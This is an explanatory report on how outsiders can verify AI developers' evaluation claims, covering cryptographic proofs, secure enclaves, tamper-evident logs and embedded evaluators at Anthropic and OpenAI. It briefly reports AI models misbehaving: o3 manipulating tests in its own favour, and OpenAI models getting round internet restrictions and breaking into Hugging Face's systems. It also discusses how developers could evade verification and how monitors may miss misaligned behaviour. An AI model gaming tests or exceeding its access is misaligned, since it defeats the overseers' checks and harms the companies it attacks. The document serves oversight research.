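FlashProve does not yet work for longer tests. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), it handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, and making proofs takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as processing the same text normally. Government testers allowed Kimi K3 100 million tokens for each attempt to attack a simulated network. At FlashProve's speed, proving an attempt of that length would take ten and a half days, even if the system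 could handle it.

Proofs also need exact whole-number arithmetic, but AI services use floating-point numbers, and their rounding can vary with the hardware and with how the service groups requests. Developers of proof systems therefore build an integer version of the model, and their proofs apply to that version. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5 picks the same next token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. For two newer Qwen models, the integer versions score within 1.6 points of the originals on the MMLU exam questions. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies generated in the ordinary way matched the first choice of FlashProve's integer model at every position.

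A proved score of 58 per cent would therefore belong to a slightly different model from the one on sale. A gap of 1.6 points is most of the distance from that score to the 60 per cent threshold. The developer could avoid the problem by selling the integer version it tested.

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, instead keeps the ordinary floating-point model and checks a random sample of its calculations, allowing for rounding. This suits Song's purpose of catching developers who charge for a large model and run a cheaper one, but it is too loose for verifying test scores. Under the default settings, a developer could replace just under half of the generated tokens in every reply and still pass. If a 1,000-token reply ends with the answer to a multiple-choice question, the developer could falsify that answer by changing only one token.

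Each of Solberg's proofs reveals a little about the model, and about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, so Solberg recommends the system for auditors of open-weight models. FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's design.

Zero-knowledge proofs are strongest on two of the four claims, the computation and the identity of the model. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a research meeting, describes proving which version is running as tractable with current methods, and commercially useful because developers also want protection against tampering by insiders. But the proofs do not keep the test secret from the developer, who has to run the model on the questions to produce them. They also give no information about other runs. South and colleagues suggest that developers save time by running the model first and proving the results afterwards, which would let a developer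 look at ten scores and prove only the best.

### From loading the model to the signed result

A secure enclave relies on hardware instead of mathematics, and it can keep the questions from the developer. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe the whole process for a developer and an auditor who do not trust each other:

1. An enclave starts from published software and creates a new pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but the private key that decrypts it never leaves the enclave.
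2. The chip signs an attestation containing a hash of the enclave's software and the public key.
3. The developer and the auditor each check the chip's signature and compare the hash with that of the software they have approved. Only then does the developer encrypt the weights, and the auditor the questions and scoring code, and send them in.
4. The enclave decrypts both and runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area from which neither the model's code nor the auditor's can interfere with the rest.
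5. One total score leaves the enclave, and the chip signs a second attestation that ties this score to the hashes of the model, the questions and the scoring code. The enclave publishes it in a public log.
6. Customers later use the model inside another enclave, which loads the weights only if their hash matches the one in the log.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, against 2.04 on the same number of processor cores without an enclave and 202 on a GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 without the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU. Most of the slowdown came from running on CPUs, because Nitro Enclaves do not support GPUs. They expect an overhead of perhaps five times with suitable GPUs.

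Schnabl and colleagues also had to fit the model into the enclave's memory, so they rounded its weights to four bits. The rounded model answered 51.4 per cent of MMLU questions correctly, while the fuller version on the GPU answered 58.9 per cent. They attribute the difference to precision and context size. In their design, an enclave can do the rounding and attest that the small model came from the large one, but this doesn't show that the two perform equally well. A developer whose model must score below a threshold would have a reason to prefer testing the rounded one.

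GPUs with a confidential mode remove most of the speed penalty. In an early comparison from 2024, Rajore and colleagues measured 0.0530 seconds per sample for Llama 2 7B without protection and 0.0535 seconds in an enclave. Cryptographic computation, shared between the developer's machine and the test owner's, took 12.3 seconds. At these speeds, the 500 virology questions would take about 27 seconds in an enclave and an hour and 42 minutes with cryptography. With cryptography, the two machines would also exchange about 19 terabytes of data, based on the volume Rajore and colleagues recorded, but neither side would need to trust a chip maker.

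### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

In 2024 Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute rehearsed an enclave evaluation with GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a biology dataset. Neither side had anything secret to protect. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the first such evaluation with real secrets on both sides, a pilot by Google DeepMind. Its partners were Singapore's AI Safety Institute, the non-profit OpenMined, the evaluation institute AVERI and MLCommons, a consortium that maintains benchmarks.

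*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) is the technical report, and everyone who wrote it works for an organisation that took part. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model whose weights Google had not published. AVERI tested it with prompts from the reserve set of MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark, which no model had processed before. These prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's institute used its own private prompts, written to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the prompts or the model's replies, and the evaluators could not see the weights. AVERI's staff decrypted the replies to their prompts and judged them.

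The enclave ran code only after both sides had approved it, but each side may also want to keep parts of its code secret. Trask and colleagues therefore let either side black out passages, as long as the hidden code uses only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. An evaluator can then approve code without reading all of it.

The pilot did not fully achieve this. Rewriting Gemini's software to use only open-source components was too much work, so the evaluators could not inspect or restrict all of the code that handled their prompts. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted the arrangement. The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, but outsiders cannot rebuild it and get the same hash, because each build uses private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation.

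These gaps matter because Google both ran the cloud and owned the model in the pilot, so the evaluators had to keep their prompts from the company running the machine. An enclave protects its users from that company unless it colludes with the chip maker. There is no sign that Google tried to read the prompts, but the evaluators depended on its good faith more than the phrase "double-blind" implies.

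Trask and colleagues show that the test could run but report no scores, so readers cannot tell how safe the model was. They also do not describe comparing the weights that Google loaded with those behind its public service. Their main practical finding is that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing, for which they cite an overhead below 5 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The largest models would need many GPUs joined in one protected cluster, which they name as their next step.

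### The completeness gap

An attestation is evidence about a single run. In the earlier hacking example, a model over the limit had about an 80 per cent chance of passing at least once in five runs. Its developer could do all five runs in an enclave and publish only the attestation from a passing one. That attestation would be genuine, but the institution would have no way to learn of the other four runs.

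Good enclave design makes this worse in one respect, because it leaves the enclave with no record of earlier test runs. Schnabl and colleagues start every session with empty memory so that no trace of one user's prompts reaches the next. Somebody therefore has to count the runs outside the enclave.

The test's owner can count the runs if the questions can be decrypted only inside an enclave. The owner encrypts the 500 questions and releases the key to one approved enclave at a time, recording each release. No readable copy exists anywhere else, so the number of releases is the most runs that could have taken place. The pilot came close to this, because nothing could run without the evaluator's approval. The owner has to record each release before the questions are decrypted, because in Trask and colleagues' scheme the party that hosts the enclave can switch it off. If a run were recorded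 only when it produced a score, a developer could abandon runs without a record and keep trying until it got a result it liked.

A public log stops the owner or the developer from changing the count later. Each entry eᵢ gets a hash that includes the hash of the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ).

Deleting or altering an old entry changes every later hash, so a reader who kept a copy of the latest hash will notice. This check detects removed or altered entries, but not entries that should have been made and weren't. An institution can enforce logging for its own test by accepting only scores whose key release is in the log, and by treating a release without a score as a missing result.

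These measures count every run of one secret test, but a developer can still write 500 similar questions and practise on those without leaving an entry in any log. To rule that out, an institution would need a record of everything the developer's computers did.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that could keep such a record. A second processor would sit beside each AI chip and monitor the data and instructions going in and out. Both would be in a sealed case that erases its secret keys if anyone tampers with it. The processors could combine their records into a signed statement about a whole set of chips. This could be the kind of negative claim that completeness requires, for example that no model above a certain size has ever been trained on them.

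Measuring the total amount of computing would not be enough to detect a hidden test. Running the 500 questions through Llama 4 Maverick takes roughly 10¹⁶ operations, assuming 1,024 tokens per question and two operations for each parameter in use. That is several billion times less than the 10²⁶ operations above which California's law applies to a training run. The processor would have to record which model ran on which inputs, and recognise a test among billions of ordinary requests. The guarantee also covers only the chips that carry the device, so the institution needs a reliable list of the developer's other chips. Petrie and colleagues consider some version of the design feasible, but say that several technical problems remain and that early versions may have to compromise on security.

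### What a training record can show

It is easier to ensure that a record is complete for training than for testing, because training changes the model's weights. A training record has to lead step by step from the starting weights to the finished ones, so a missing step leaves a gap. Testing doesn't change the weights, so a test can be left out of the record without leaving such a gap.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) uses this property. For every training step, its software records a compressed sketch of the weights before and after, a fingerprint of the data and the state of the training algorithm. It links these entries in a chain of hashes like the one above. It also repeats a random sample of steps to check that the declared data and method produce the recorded change. A checker can then find out whether a particular text was in the training data or was left out, which is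 directly relevant to contamination. On a model with 2 billion parameters, the largest tested, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

The protection depends on how many steps the software repeats. If it repeats each step with probability p and the developer cheats in k steps, the chance that it misses all of them is (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 1 per cent, cheating in 300 steps goes undetected about 5 per cent of the time. Cheating in a single step, which could contain five hundred short questions, goes undetected 99 per cent of the time. Liu and Sharma's full analysis also covers attempts to forge the sketches.

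The method works for models whose weights the checker can obtain, and works more fully if the training data is also open. It does not work for models that customers can reach only through the company's interface, which is how the largest developers sell most of their models. The fingerprints identify exact passages, so the method would probably miss a reworded question. A developer could also tune a model's instructions on the test, or use the scores to choose between finished models, without adding anything to the training record.

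The table judges each method against the four claims.

| Method | Score came from the stated computation | Model is the stated one | Questions stayed secret | No other runs took place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes, for an integer version of the model | Yes, if the public service proves its replies against the same hash | No, the developer needs them to make the proof | No |
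| Cryptographic computation by two parties | Yes, if both follow the protocol | No, the developer can enter any weights | Yes | For these questions only, because their owner takes part in every run |
| Secure enclave | Yes, if the hardware is sound | Yes, if the public service runs in an enclave too | Yes, if the evaluator can check all the code | No |
| Enclave with counted key releases and a public log | Yes, if the hardware is sound | Yes, if the public service runs in an enclave too | Yes, if the evaluator can check all the code | For these questions only |
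| Training Witnesses | No, the record mainly concerns training | Ties the weights to their training | Shows whether the exact text was in the training data | No |
| Hardware-enabled guarantees (proposed) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the evaluator can check all the code | For the chips that carry the device |

### Who still has to be trusted

Enclaves move trust from the developer to the chip maker. Trask and colleagues explain that a chip's signature is only as trustworthy as the secret numbers the maker put into the chip and the certificates that authenticate them. The lowest layers of the software are closed-source, so users have to trust Intel or AMD for those. Trask and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that these layers are the same for every customer, which makes them hard to use against a single victim.

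Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several makers, which makes results harder to forge but leaks more likely. If an attacker has an independent 5 per cent chance of breaking each maker's enclave, using three makers cuts the chance of forging all the results to 0.0125 per cent, but raises the chance that at least one enclave leaks the weights or the questions to about 14 per cent. An institution that cares mainly about honest scores would accept this, but a developer worried about its weights probably would not. Researchers have also defeated enclaves through physical access to the machine and through side effects of its operation, which is a particular concern when the developer owns the machine.

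Someone also has to decide which software the enclaves may run, check that the scoring code counts correctly, and withdraw approval when a weakness is found. Trask and colleagues hope that attestation will one day be as simple as the padlock in a web browser. The padlock depends on certificate authorities, which browser makers can expel for doing their job badly, and AI evaluation has no equivalent system.

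The September 2026 study *Beyond Training* explains why the missing certifier is a political problem as well as a technical one. Fifteen of the twenty mechanisms it examines for governing AI in use are already based on commercial technology, but they are ready only if the company running the model cooperates. An evaluation scheme cannot assume that the company it is checking will do so. The study expects shared certification authorities to come from agreements between countries, because no single jurisdiction can build them alone. Voluntary governance is weaker still, because a developer that dislikes the decisions of a certifier its industry set up and pays for can leave the scheme or find a more lenient certifier. To prevent that, an institution would need the power to refuse results that an approved certifier has not checked.

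## Outside evaluators who check the developer's evidence

Until somebody can certify such hardware and software, an institution that doubts a developer's report needs people to check it. They may work for a rival developer, test the model over the internet, read the developer's confidential evidence or work in its offices. The arrangement determines how much of the use record they see.

### Tests by a rival

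In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models, and OpenAI published its findings that August. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Test Each Other's AI Models*, the tests covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models were good at prioritizing the right instructions and keeping their hidden prompts secret. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. On questions that might lead a model to make something up, the Claude models often declined to answer, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

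A rival company that evaluates a developer's model uses tests that the developer's own staff did not write. Anthropic, quoted by VentureBeat, argued that designing such tests involves too many choices for any single team to explore them all. A rival also has the skill to find faults and a commercial reason to look for them, though it has some reason to be lenient if it expects to be tested in return.

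But the two companies tested only models that were already on sale, so the results came too late to affect their release. OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 when it published its results. Neither company saw which tests the other had previously run, or how often.

### Testing through an interface

Developers often let government institutes and independent laboratories test a model before its release, through a connection to the developer's servers. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI stated that outside testers had received early copies of o3 and the final launch candidates. OpenAI describes this work as open-ended and says outside teams choose their own methods. For GPT-5, the testing covered long autonomous tasks, deception, cyberattacks and the planning of laboratory work.

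Testers who have both an early and a late copy of a model can check whether a score changed between them, which a rival with only the public model cannot do. They have a complete log of their own runs but no log of the developer's, and they usually cannot confirm that the final candidate is the model customers later receive.

Outside evaluators also have limited time. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR, a nonprofit that has evaluated models for several of the largest developers, had less time with o3 and o4-mini than with OpenAI's earlier o1. METR expected that more effort to draw out the models' abilities would have produced higher scores. It also noticed that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. METR thought that testing abilities before release is not enough to manage the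 risks, however much time the testers have.

### Reviewing the developer's own report

A reviewer can also start from the developer's argument and check whether the evidence supports it. In March 2026, METR reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March, and METR reviewed that too. METR published both reviews with a list of the differences.

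METR then reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on the danger of AI systems automating AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had a draft of Anthropic's internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages missing from the public version. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and expected Anthropic to change the public version (METR, 2026).

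On 20 October 2026, METR assessed the section of Anthropic's August report called "Misalignment in high-stakes settings". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

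One reason was that METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose an institution is 90 per cent sure that a model is aligned, and that a set of tests reassures it about 95 per cent of aligned models. If the tests would also reassure it about 80 per cent of misaligned models, a good result raises its confidence only to

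(0.90 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.80) ≈ 0.91.

If they would reassure it about only 10 per cent of misaligned models, the same result would raise its confidence to 99 per cent. An institution that sees only the good result cannot tell these two cases apart.

METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. These led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for withholding them, since describing what a monitor misses helps anyone who wants to evade it. But without METR, nobody outside the company would have known that the public evidence gave too favourable a picture.

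An argument that models are safe because they lack certain abilities also stops holding as they improve. Two weeks later METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, so reassurance based on what they could not do in July may not last long.

A reviewer of this kind learns much more than someone who only tests the model through an interface, but mostly about runs that the developer chose to describe. The reviewer can ask whether there were other runs but cannot look for them.

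### Working inside the company

Embedded evaluators can, at least in principle, examine a developer's evidence themselves. They have nearly the same access as an employee to the developer's systems, staff and documents, and usually work in its offices. Charnock and colleagues at the research organisation GovAI note that inspectors already work on site in banks, nuclear power stations and food factories. The first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer took place in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic.

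An investigation at OpenAI that summer showed how little outside investigators can do in a short visit. During internal testing, OpenAI's models had got round the restrictions on their internet access and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated. They had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, Charnock and colleagues report. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

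In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised outsiders "employee-like access" too.

#### Anthropic's terms

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work. Its six members have company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Their access excludes customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) adds that Anthropic can share architectural details after internal approval,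 and that the embedded team is walled off from METR's other staff.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports on the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted text.

Other evaluators have fewer rights. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Only METR is in the top tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report, is in the lowest tier, though Anthropic says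 it will consider giving SecureBio more access after the review.

A METR report of 5 November shows that redaction can make an outside evaluation harder to check even when relations are good. For about 11 weeks, in a project separate from the embedded team, METR studied internal data and interviewed staff to find out how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the published version omits some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, admitted that "we redacted a lot" and that this makes METR's work harder to check, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would also show competitors how to go faster, which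 would make the risks worse. The argument is reasonable, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

#### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors and gave each a subject:

- Apollo Research is investigating whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
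- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, is reviewing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training runs.

Goodfire's position is the least like an auditor's. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of them.

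Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months, and they may examine only agreed claims, models and periods. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold or redact information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the evaluators' right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work as essential.

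Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the terms Transluce accepted. Its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, have access to a handful of models for six weeks from early December, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read selected alignment tests and many transcripts of earlier training and evaluation runs. They can request more, and will report which requests OpenAI granted or refused. They may not publish any results about internal-only models, but OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the foundation behind the company, will get the complete findings. Transluce writes that this access is not comparable to an employee's.

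OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. In September, its principles for outside assessors already included time to fix problems before a report appears (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is sensible when a report describes a weakness that attackers could use. Otherwise, it mainly gives the company time to release the model before customers can read about the problem.

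#### How the terms compare with GovAI's advice

Charnock and colleagues published their recommendations in September, before either company had announced its terms.

| | Charnock and colleagues recommend | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | At least the monitoring of internal AI agents, the security controls on them, and model alignment | Risks, incidents and company practices | An agreed subject for each assessor |
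| Access | The same as employees who do similar work, with reasons for any refusal | Close to that of internal risk teams, with three exclusions | Selected models, data and documents |
| Duration | Continuous | Ongoing | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Conversations with staff | All relevant staff | As between colleagues, with the same exclusions | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
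| Redaction | A narrow right, with a note of any redaction that affects the conclusions | Narrow categories, and METR may criticise their use | Confidential information, and assessors may explain the effect |
| Publication | A detailed report at least every quarter | No veto | No veto on unfavourable findings, but possible delays and, for Transluce, nothing on internal-only models |

Anthropic's terms are much closer to the recommendations than OpenAI's. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the main purpose of embedding them. OpenAI defends its approach by saying that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't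 be enough* (2026). OpenAI's agreement with Transluce envisages a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027.

Charnock and colleagues also want a senior employee at the developer to be accountable for reviewing the findings, and the company to publish which recommendations it will adopt. They also say serious disputes should go to the board or a similar body, and eventually to a government agency. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, but no further.

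Both companies invited their evaluators and can presumably stop inviting them. In a pilot that METR ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI early in 2026, any company could withdraw partway, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. OpenAI's pilots have end dates, so it can end an evaluator's access by not renewing. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but a bank cannot send its examiners away because they have a legal right to be there.

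### How much of the use record each checker sees

The kinds of check differ more in what they reveal about the developer's own runs than in which model the checker can test.

| Check | Models available | What the checker sees of the use record |
|---|---|---|
| Tests by a rival | Released models | Only the rival's own runs |
| Testing through an interface | Often unreleased models too | Only the tester's own runs |
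| Review of an internal report | Often none | The runs the developer describes, and its answers to questions |
| Embedded work with an agreed scope | Selected models | Records of the selected tests or training run |
| Embedded work with employee-like access | The models internal risk teams use | Potentially most of it, if the developer kept a record |

At OpenAI, METR can draw samples from the copies of the model saved during one training run, and from the model's recorded attempts at tasks. Sampling is a good way to find common faults. If one attempt in 1,000 shows a certain kind of misbehaviour, a random sample of 3,000 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one example. The calculation holds only if METR draws from all the attempts, and it applies only to that run.

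Employee-like access would be the best of these for the virology report. An evaluator could search the company's systems for every run of the 500 questions, ask the team about the instructions it abandoned and compare the tested version with the one on sale. But if the developer never logged its trial runs, the evaluator would have no logs to search. Embedded evaluators therefore need a use record almost as much as regulators do, and they are better placed to notice when it is incomplete.

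### Assurance levels

Readers of an outside report need to know how deeply the evaluators looked. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose in January 2026. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole organisation.

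AAL-1 matches the best practice in AI when the proposal appeared, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the starting point for all advanced AI. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art. AAL-2 gives auditors more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and covers risks across the company. At AAL-4, the highest level, auditors can rule out any deception by the company that would materially affect their conclusions.

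Brundage and colleagues think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. The technical difficulty is that no existing log or proof covers everything a developer's computers do, so an auditor cannot rule out hidden runs.

Outside evaluation is hard to organise because a profession of AI auditors barely exists. Brundage and colleagues want accreditation for auditors and an oversight body modelled on the American board that supervises the auditors of listed companies, which are institutions that financial auditing had decades to build. They also want pilots of the two upper levels, and research to make them affordable.

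METR's employee-like access at Anthropic seems closest to AAL-2, since METR can check statements against internal systems. It does not reach the top level because six people cannot examine everything a company of that size does, and they would have trouble detecting a determined attempt to hide runs from them.

### Staff who talk to evaluators

Employees can tell evaluators things that aren't in any document, such as which results worried a team and which tests it quietly dropped. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that staff help evaluators find their blind spots. Von Arx also criticised OpenAI for giving its assessors no access to employees' Slack messages.

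On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Mowshowitz, all three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

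The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a joint letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. Both accounts may be true, because someone whose job is to inform outside evaluators can break a confidentiality rule in doing that job, especially if the rule is vague. The effect on other employees depends more on what they believe happened than on what did happen. For example, an engineer who knows that the virology team ran its test nine times now has a reason to check with a lawyer before telling an evaluator.

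OpenAI's terms for its assessors also formally limit whom Apollo can speak to and what it can publish. OpenAI selects the authorised staff Apollo can speak to, though Apollo may suggest names. NPR reports that if other employees approach the assessors, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish information from discussions with staff unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. OpenAI calls this confirmation an "attestation", which is different from the signed statements that secure hardware produces. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

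Such a rule has some justification, because employees can be mistaken or know only part of the story, but it works badly for abandoned runs. If the engineer tells Apollo about the nine runs and no log survives, OpenAI decides whether the public hears of them. Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement.

In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Balesni recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and asking colleagues why they had to negotiate after Altman's public promise. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. According to Reuters, METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews. These would help only if employees trusted that nobody would punish them for what they said.

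### What companies do with the findings

Even an evaluator with full access achieves little if the company ignores the result. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Harvard study from November 2026, looked for public evidence of what happened after outsiders reported a problem. It collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under developers' own published safety frameworks.

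The researchers considered 179 of the findings significant enough to call for a response from the company. For 154 of them, or 86 per cent, they found no specific and proportionate public response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but binding government action for only one.

These figures probably overstate how often companies do nothing. The study counts only responses that the company made public and explicitly linked to the finding, so a developer that quietly retrained its model the following week would count as not having responded. Companies may prefer to make repairs quietly, because announcing them draws attention to the fault. Some findings may also have been about models that were soon to be replaced.

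But as with the original report, the institution cannot tell an unannounced repair from no repair. The evaluator could settle the matter by testing the new version, and the study recommends formal mechanisms for response, verification and follow-up like those regulators use for food, medicines and transport. The use record could help by linking each finding to the version in which the developer dealt with it and showing the new score beside the old one.

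### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Reuters reported that experts were concerned about Anthropic and OpenAI choosing their own reviewers. The companies had also sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic became more open as its talks went on.

The clearest evidence on how such choices affect an auditor comes from factories. The Indian state of Gujarat required polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured emissions and reported to the state's regulator. The plants chose the auditors and paid them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For 233 of them they changed the system:

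- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians measured a random sample of the readings again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more for accurate readings.

The other plants kept the old system, in which many readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors there reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

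The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from no longer letting plants choose and pay their auditors. The repeated measurements may have mattered as much. Smoke is also easier to audit than a language model, because the limit and the measurement method are fixed and a second technician can repeat the reading the next day. An AI evaluator often has to devise the test, and two honest evaluators may get different scores because they use different elicitation methods.

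Some AI evaluators avoid the most obvious conflict of interest by taking no payment from the developers they assess. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, although developers give it free access to their models, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing. These evaluators still depend on developers for access, which matters as much to their work as fees did to the auditors in Gujarat. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may worry that the company will invite someone else next time. METR's blunt review in October suggests that this worry has not silenced it, but METR is well known and hard to replace, and a smaller organisation might be more careful. The commercial stakes can also be large.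 Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before choosing it as an assessor.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, that standard terms stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people wait for a period before moving between auditors and developers. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

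A scheme closer to the one in Gujarat would have developers pay into a common fund. A regulator would assign evaluators at random from an approved list, and a second evaluator would rerun a sample of each one's tests on the same version of the model. There may be too few qualified evaluators for this to work yet, and a developer might reasonably object to opening its systems to an organisation it did not choose. Banks already do this with their examiners, which shows that companies can accept it when the law requires it. Illinois's law will instead have each large developer retain its own auditor from 2028, as the factories in Gujarat did before the scheme.
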